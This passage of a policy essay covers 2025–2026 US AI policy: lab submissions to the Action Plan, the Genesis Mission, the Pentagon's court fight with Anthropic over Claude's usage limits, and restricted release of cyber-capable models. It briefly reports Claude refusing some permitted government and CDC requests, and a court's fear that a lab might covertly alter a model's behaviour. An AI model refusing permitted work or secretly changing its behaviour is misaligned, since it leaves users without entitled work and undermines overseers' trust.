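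Anthropic (2025) treated China mainly as an adversary that might smuggle American chips or steal a finished model. It expected "powerful AI", systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. If China stole such a model, it would have the product of chips that export controls deny it. Anthropic did not think that DeepSeek's R1 was itself a national-security danger, but in Anthropic's tests R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious from the wording.

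Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) names China only in a passage on patents. US patent grants to China had grown by more than 30% in a year, and Google wanted to keep a procedure for challenging patents granted by mistake. Elsewhere the response refers to a "global AI competition" without naming an opponent.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
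|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | New transmission lines, faster permits, loans and guarantees, priority for data-centre equipment | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027, faster permits, use of federal land | Transmission and permit reform, public help with the risk of new power sources |
| Export controls | Keep three tiers of countries but move more of them into the top tier | Tighten them, starting with Nvidia's H20 chip | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less |
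| Copyright | Protect AI training as fair use | No request | Protect AI training through fair use and similar exceptions |
| State AI laws | Override those on frontier-model security | No request | Override those on frontier models |
| Testing | Voluntary, with legal protection in return | Build federal capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the home government's results |

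The companies disagree most about export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies at the top and China at the bottom. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but remove the caps on how much computing power a country could buy. He described the choice in commercial terms, as a "total addressable market" of the whole world minus China and its few allies. Anthropic worried that smugglers might exploit a provision that let buyers in the middle tier order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Google complained that the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers such as itself.

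Each of the three companies gave advice that suited its own interests. Anthropic sells no chips, so tighter controls on them do little harm to its business and hold back its Chinese rivals. This doesn't make its argument about smuggling wrong.

### Commercial requests with a security argument

Copyright is the clearest example. Lehane argues that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work regardless of the law, and that if American companies lack fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". This shows at most that American labs need the material, not that they should get it free. Congress could require publishers to license their work at a set price, which would give the labs the same data as their Chinese rivals. Google made much the same request without the security argument. It said that copyright exceptions spare developers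 long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners, which is an ordinary business reason.

*OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reported the connection the day OpenAI filed, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* said the platforms were using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies. Publishers had an interest of their own, and Just Security lists their trade group, the News/Media Alliance, among the other respondents.

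OpenAI's request about state laws is more elaborate. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and proposed that companies could volunteer to share information about their models with a single federal office, which could test the models at secure government sites. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on frontier-model security. He cites California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, as an example of such rules. The government would learn more about frontier models, which would benefit security. But it would give up other people's legal protection in exchange, and a company that disliked the terms could stay out. Google also wanted to limit liability, arguing that developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers.

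A third request concerns the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first and direct industrial output for national defence. The commission had wanted that priority for a government AGI programme, while Lehane wanted it for the gas turbines, transformers and switchgear that data centres need. His request would use a wartime power to speed up commercial construction. Other buyers of the equipment would wait longer, and private companies would own what was built with it.

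Google told the White House that government systems relying on "legacy" vendors were in many cases an unacceptable national-security risk, and asked it to act against anticompetitive licensing and bundling. Google didn't name the vendors, but it sells cloud services to the government and would gain if agencies left those vendors.

Some of the security arguments are better than these. Anthropic expected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of electricity. Developers who could not get that much power in the United States might train in authoritarian countries that were already offering it cheaply, where the local government could steal the model weights or cut off the supply. Anthropic benefits from more electricity, but the danger is specific and more domestic power would address it. Anthropic also said that if evidence showed critical national-security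 risks, the law should require companies like it to test for them. That would place a burden on Anthropic, although it already ran such tests and a new rival might not. OpenAI's request for federal money to build models trained on classified data, such as models for nuclear work, is also reasonable because they have no commercial market.

### What the Action Plan gave them

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. It opens with a statement by Trump that calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national-security imperative. The introduction compares the AI race to the space race and promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It is signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and by David Sacks and Marco Rubio, his advisers on AI and national security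 respectively. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, noted that the plan treats dominance in AI as a foundation of American security.

The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, includes deregulation, open models, scientific research and the government's own use of AI. The second, on infrastructure, mainly covers permits, electricity, chip factories and secure data centres. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines selling American AI to allies with export controls, tests of frontier models and protection against biological threats.

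Under the plan, the government deals directly with the labs mostly as a customer. The White House wants every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model to have access to one, and it wants the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, to offer agencies a choice of several. The Pentagon is to list the tasks it can automate. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the plan, also recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. That goes further than ordinary purchasing, but the companies would have agreed to it beforehand.

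One purchasing rule requires agencies to contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The rule formally governs only what the government buys, but it could also influence what the public gets, because a lab may not want to maintain one model for agencies and another for everyone else.

The White House was much more cautious as a supervisor. The plan recommended that officials evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed this because it acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new dangers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would conduct these evaluations in partnership with the developers. The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, found that most of the safety measures were guidance, standards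 and voluntary evaluations, but it expected at least some binding national-security rules to follow. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were an early example of what such rules can do.

Under the plan, whether to publish a model's weights or keep them closed is "fundamentally up to the developer". The White House preferred open models, partly because they could become global standards, but it offered encouragement and cheaper computing power instead of orders. It also told officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations for theories of liability that burden AI innovation, which would reduce supervision.

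The government would own very little under the plan. It would open federal land to data centres, build secure computing environments for restricted data and pay for automated laboratories, none of which would give it a frontier model. The plan mentions the Defense Production Act only as one of several ways to fund manufacturing technology such as robotics, not as a way to get priority access to the labs' computers.

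The plan favoured the companies, though more on some subjects than others. It promised them all faster permits and more electricity. The White House also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, which CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* said closely matched what several major companies had said about a "patchwork" of regulations. OpenAI and Google had requested more, but overriding state law takes an act of Congress, as Lehane conceded in a footnote. None of the plan's headings mentions copyright. Anthropic could point to sections on enforcing chip controls and closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own submission, but that it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. In a further submission that October, OpenAI (2025)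 said it was pleased that the plan recognised how critical AI was to American interests.

The Action Plan therefore uses national-security language to support a policy that leaves frontier AI in private hands. This could be consistent if the government believes that a lightly regulated industry will advance faster than China's, and that this will make the country safer. But the country's security then depends on decisions by companies that are trying to win customers, and the plan gives officials few ways to overrule them if commercial and security aims conflict.

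### The memorandum of October 2024

Nine months before the plan, on 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, addressed mainly to defence and intelligence agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, AI companies' main point of contact for voluntary safety tests. A separate framework set rules for how national-security agencies could use AI and banned some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

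Biden's memorandum was more plainly about security than Trump's plan, but neither put the labs under government control. Testing was voluntary under both, and the companies decided what to release. The main difference is that Biden's framework restrained government agencies' own use of AI, while Trump's plan concentrates on removing federal and state restraints on industry.

The labs saw some continuity. The Biden order that Trump rescinded was separate from the memorandum, and in March 2025 Anthropic was still urging the White House to use the memorandum and its framework to speed up government purchases. Google asked officials to preserve existing guidelines on prohibited uses and risk management in national-security work. Evidently, a military supplier can see an advantage in clear rules about how the military may use its product. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed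 how much such rules could matter.

### How the Genesis Mission works

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that comes closest to a government AI project. Its preamble calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order's purpose is to speed up science with AI, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, so it is quite different from the 2024 commission's proposal, which used the same analogy.

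The Energy Department runs the mission because it owns 17 national laboratories, some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of scientific data. The secretary of energy must connect these in an "American Science and Security Platform". Researchers would use the data to train foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) for particular sciences. AI agents would then propose hypotheses, run simulations and, in laboratories with suitable robots, carry out experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. Kratsios coordinates the other agencies. The mission's director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

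The secretary also had to propose at least 20 scientific problems of national importance for the platform to work on, in fields including fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website mentions new alloys and polymers for defence alongside research into dark matter and cheaper power.

The mission's goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science within a decade appears in the Department of Energy's launch press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), not in the executive order. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, which would be a sharp change from the recent trend. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says in *The Genesis Mission* that research productivity has stalled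 worldwide, with spending and the number of researchers growing faster than the number of breakthroughs. Nobody is sure why. The easy discoveries may be gone, or the boundaries between disciplines may confine scientists to narrow problems.

It is also unclear what should double. CSIS describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student runs in four years. By that measure, AI has already raised productivity enormously, but experiments are an input to discovery, and a laboratory can run many useless ones. CSIS thinks scientists and policymakers still have to work out how to define and track research output. Until they do, the department could claim success by choosing any measure that has grown.

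The Energy Department's website lists eight corporate collaborators: Nvidia, OpenAI's government business, IBM, Microsoft, AMD, Amazon's cloud division, Google and Oracle. CSIS also names Anthropic among the announced partners and says the companies' precise role had yet to be defined. The order lets the secretary use several legal forms, including joint research agreements, and requires him to set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. So the government would own the laboratories and the platform, but the order leaves ownership of discoveries, such as one an OpenAI model makes with federal data, to later negotiation.

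The order gave the secretary 60 days to propose the problems, 90 to identify available computers, 120 to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 to review the robotic laboratories. By 21 August 2026, after 270 days, he was to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one problem, if funding was available. That wording requires only an attempt. A first annual report to the president was due on 24 November 2026, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it. The department's website describes what the platform will do, including plans to open parts of it to qualified researchers and companies, but gives no results. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the order or the website whether the August demonstration took place or what it achieved.

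CSIS foresaw difficulties with staff, data and money. The laboratories can't match industry salaries for AI specialists, and budget cuts and departures had already strained their staff. Federal data sits on incompatible networks under different legal restrictions, and much of what scientists produce at the department's facilities ends up on university computers. Moving existing resources to the platform would take funds or computer time from other research. Scientists who lose access to a supercomputer as a result could reasonably question whether Genesis has raised national productivity at all.

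### Is it another Manhattan Project?

McKenzie reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, invoked both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and that Kratsios called Genesis the largest marshalling of the government's scientific apparatus since Apollo.

Genesis has a historical link to the Manhattan Project, from which the Energy Department and its laboratories grew. The order brings national-security sites and production plants into the mission, as well as universities. The platform must meet rules on classified information, and the secretary must vet its users. The government pays for the laboratories, owns the platform and decides who has access. Of the policies Washington adopted in 2024 and 2025, Genesis comes closest to making the state an owner. Its ownership covers the system for doing science but not the frontier models that feed into it, which still belong to the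 AI labs.

In other respects the comparison fails. The Manhattan Project had one product, and anyone could tell whether it worked, whereas Genesis has at least 20 problems to solve and a goal that nobody has yet defined. The wartime project also depended on secrecy, but Gil argues publicly for openness. The day after the launch, he and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science* that AI can be a true partner in research only if scientists open their data, methods, code and results to public scrutiny. That approach would suit fusion research but not the protection of a decisive weapon. The order allows for both openness and secrecy by applying classification rules where they are relevant, but CSIS complains that it contains no framework for choosing between them.

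CSIS suggests another parallel in 1945, when Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime research, proposed a permanent system of public funding for science. Like Genesis, his approach relied on universities and company laboratories instead of central command. But Bush had the urgency of the war to help him, and he could build new institutions without taking away a laboratory's budget to pay for them. Gil and Kratsios have to reorganise old institutions without emergency powers. This seems a better comparison than the Manhattan Project, and it makes the mission look harder.

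### Public and private money

The difference in scale is clearest as a share of national output. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, by the usual estimate. The government spent most of that between 1942 and 1945, when the American economy produced roughly $200 billion a year, so the project took about a quarter of 1% of output on average and more at its peak. The same average share of today's economy of about $32 trillion would be $80 billion a year. This is consistent with the estimate in *The New Atlantis* that $100 billion a year is close to the equivalent of the project's peak.

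The executive order that launched Genesis commits no funding, as McKenzie points out, and CSIS concludes that the administration meant to redeploy what the Energy Department already had. Only Congress can appropriate money, and the order repeatedly makes its instructions depend on available appropriations. In the autumn of 2026, the science-policy news service McKenzie writes for reported that decisions on science spending would have to wait for a lame-duck Congress. The supercomputers and laboratories are worth a great deal, but most of that spending would have happened without Genesis, so counting it as the cost of a new national project would be misleading.

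Private companies are spending much more. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital expenditure for the year, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported. That was 77% more than in 2025. By July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet had raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the total has probably grown. The $725 billion equals about 2.3% of American output, roughly nine times the Manhattan Project's average share.

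The companies build some of those data centres abroad and use many of them for ordinary cloud services, so not all of the sum is an investment in frontier AI. Even if only a ninth of it were, the four companies' investment would match the Manhattan Project's average share of output. Unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, the companies also expect to make a profit.

Three of the four, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are among the Energy Department's listed collaborators. The department can offer them data, scientific instruments and difficult problems, and it needs their computing power and AI expertise, which far exceed its own. In 1942 the government was paying for nearly everything and could dictate terms to its contractors, but in Genesis it has to persuade partners that can walk away. This gives them considerable influence over the ownership and licensing rules that the secretary has yet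 to agree with them.

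## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

Like the Energy Department's partners in Genesis, the companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, are free to withdraw. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to give up two limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work and from every company that deals with the armed forces. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. She ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she identifies the facts that neither side disputed, and most of the account relies on those.

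### The contract and the demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security work. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same maximum that summer. The full $200 million is little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

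Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave its commercial customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

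In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose title was now Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals as well.

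Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He gave different reasons for his two refusals. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records about people than its staff could ever read, but a model can read them all. Improvements in models might remove the first objection but would strengthen the second.

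### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable. He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

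On 26 February Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Neither post cited any legal authority, as *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out the following Monday.

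The agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its platform that day, the Treasury ended all use of them, and the office that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked the company what the orders meant for them.

The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael signed on 2 March while he was still negotiating with Amodei. It said that the risk from Anthropic had grown during the talks from a manageable business problem into an "unacceptable national security threat". Michael cited the company's terms, its supposed demand for a role in approving operations, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an Anthropic executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in an operation. Hegseth signed the designation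 on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here."

### What each label forbids

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each under a different law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One used Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which grew out of a 2010 act. Congress worried at the time that hostile powers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems through global supply chains. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The secretary may exclude a supplier from contracts for such systems only after finding that no less intrusive measure would do and explaining this to Congress.

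The other letter used Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The crucial difference in wording, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), is that Section 4713 covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology, so the supplier need not be an adversary. The law firm A&O Shearman says that only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review decisions under this law. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and did so on 9 March.

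| Measure | Legal basis | What it forbade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | None cited | All federal agencies' use of Claude | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors, 27 February | None; the government later conceded this | Any business between Anthropic and a company that works with the military | Lin held it unlawful |
| First designation, 3 March | Section 3252 | Anthropic's products in contracts for national-security systems | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
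| Second designation, 3 March | Section 4713 | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

Neither designation stops a defence contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Hegseth's post barred that use too, which is why it frightened many more companies than had reason to fear the formal letters.

### The rulings

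Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation while the case was pending. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She also made clear in the order that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026).

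The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and sped up the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But it decided that a contained financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". In early June the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it.

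In her final judgment in August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects, and had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving the company no notice and no chance to reply. She also found that Section 3252 did not fit the facts, because it is aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or insisting on particular terms.

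She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Anthropic lost one argument, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, so the judgment does not settle how far a president could go with a lawful motive and a fair procedure.

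Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government stopped making that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was how much the government trusted them.

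On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his main reason, that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national-security work. Anthropic itself had said that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing, according to PJ Media, that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

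Lin ruled against one label and the D.C. Circuit let the other stand. The two results are compatible under the statutes, because one law requires an adversary and the other does not, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it in public, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, which is not protected speech. The courts were judging different measures, since only Lin had the two social media posts before her, but both designations arose from the same dispute and Hegseth signed them on the same day.

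The majority's fear has some basis. PJ Media reports that, according to the appellate record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. In 2025 a commercial version also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Because these refusals come from training, the model may refuse a use that its contract permits. However, a buyer can find such faults by testing, and they are weak evidence that a company would sabotage its own product.

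On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and in mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. As of that listing, the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, but Anthropic could still do business with other agencies and with contractors on their other work.

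### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon argues that a company makes defence policy when it forbids a lawful military use, and that Anthropic has no authority to do this because voters choose the president, Congress decides what is lawful, and nobody elected Amodei. Michael says that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. They may have meant to be flexible, but in practice this would put a company executive in the chain of command when a decision was urgent.

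Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, presents the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of something essential to a mission keeps control over its lawful uses. He sees contractors as making the problem worse. The Pentagon can stop buying Claude directly, but another company may have built Claude into a targeting or logistics system that the Pentagon depends on, and ordinary purchasing decisions don't easily control what contractors use. Lin said that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with barred suppliers, and that nobody had explained why those rules were inadequate.

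Anthropic bases its argument on a company's freedom to choose what it sells. It never asked to approve particular operations in advance, and the Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years without calling them a danger. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Disagreements between buyers and sellers normally end this way, and a switch would have left every military decision with the Pentagon.

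Anthropic's case is stronger on the label. Hegseth threatened to use it before anyone had assessed the risk, and he offered to drop the threat if the company signed. Signing a contract would not make a real saboteur less dangerous, and the government itself argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. It is also hard to believe both that a supplier is too hostile to use and that the law should force it to keep supplying. This is strong evidence that the label was a bargaining tool. The D.C. Circuit found that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which is consistent with the Pentagon using the label to obtain those terms. But the ruling establishes that Section 4713 still lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that refuses its terms.

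How much this matters depends on what counts as "lawful". In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, Anthropic's limits forbade nothing the Pentagon wanted to do, and by accepting them in a contract it would have given up only the principle that a supplier may not set such terms. Unlike a spokesman's statement, a contract remains binding after a change of policy, until it expires. Government lawyers also decide in the first instance what is lawful, often in secret. The argument from elections is strongest where Congress has legislated, and it has mostly not legislated on AI surveillance.

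### What the other labs did

Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department. Amodei wrote to his staff the same day that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater", and that much of what OpenAI and the department said about it was lies. He also claimed that the government disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump. The memo leaked a few days later. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, which is a reason to treat his description of the deal with caution.

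OpenAI's decision shows why competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth had other suppliers and could tell Amodei so. One lab's limits do little to restrain the military if another lab sells without them, though they still keep the first lab from contributing to uses it thinks are dangerous.

Some OpenAI and Google employees departed from their companies' positions and filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, writing in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the main technology trade associations also filed in support of Anthropic there. The docket lists only one outside brief for the government, from Thayer. The trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared the same treatment without any findings or process, and that they could not tell what the rules were for products Claude had already played some part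 in. They did not defend Anthropic's views on weapons.

### A buyer that wants an owner's control

Under the five tests, the Pentagon was a customer. It had not paid to train Claude and did not own the weights. But it wanted an owner's power to decide every lawful use of the model, and its purchasing power could not get it that. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the contract's maximum value. Because the measures reached far beyond the government's own contracts, Lin treated them as an exercise of sovereign power rather than a customer's choice.

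The government also depended on Anthropic. It needed the best available model and could not easily boycott one of the few companies that make such models. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, on 7 April and offered it for defending computer systems. Within weeks, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei. Lin also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos by then.

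People in the industry began to raise the possibility of nationalization, the most direct way for a state to gain an owner's control. At a summit held by Andreessen Horowitz in March 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also turned its back on the military, the result would be "the nationalization of our technology", as Futurism reported. Musk replied that this was a good point. Palantir sells to the armed forces, so Karp was recommending the course his company had already taken. He was also predicting that voters who lose their jobs to AI will not defend companies that refuse to help the country fight.

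Altman was milder, saying it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not look very likely on the current path. In 2017 he had asked for public money to match a Chinese project. He made the new remarks days after taking a Pentagon contract that was available partly because of Anthropic's limits. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought Altman did not want nationalisation, at least for now, and hoped that an agreement other labs could sign would relieve the pressure. His co-host Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was an early rehearsal for nationalisation.

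The government went only part of the way towards taking control of Anthropic. It never took the company's shares, model weights or staff, and it did not carry out its threat to compel supply. The Pentagon's court win in September lets it exclude Claude, but not use Claude on terms that Anthropic rejects. The Pentagon has also gained influence over the next supplier, which now knows that refusing a contract clause can lead to a formal finding that it endangers national security, and that a court may uphold the finding while accepting that the company meant well. A smaller contractor that depends on defence work probably can't take that risk, though a lab that earns little from the government can.

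## Government review of models before release, 2026

While the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing how the military could use Claude, officials also began to influence who could use a frontier model at all, and when. Their main concern was cyber capability, a model's skill at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

### The labs' own restrictions

The companies restricted their models before the government did. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to approved partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. R&D World (2026) puts the number of partners at about 50, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and reports that the model flagged more than 10,000 serious "zero-days", flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an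 earlier Claude model had found. Mozilla's result is better evidence of the model's ability than the number of flagged flaws, because flagging a flaw is easier than confirming it. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners and restricted a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, over biosecurity concerns.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. Less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which came out the same day, but it has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

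In September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The same month OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A lab that sells a dangerous model this way relies on its safeguards, because the public version contains the same abilities.

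The government was already testing some of these models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not allow the institute to stop a release. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, Britain's testing institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government still forced the model off the market three days after its release.

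### The order of 2 June

Mythos divided Trump's supporters, as Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw reported in *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* (2026). Populists such as Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon wanted the government to approve potentially dangerous systems before deployment. David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March, and the investor Marc Andreessen resisted mandatory rules. Over about a month, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and three other officials worked out a compromise with input from AI companies. Their draft asked developers to give the government models 90 days before public release.

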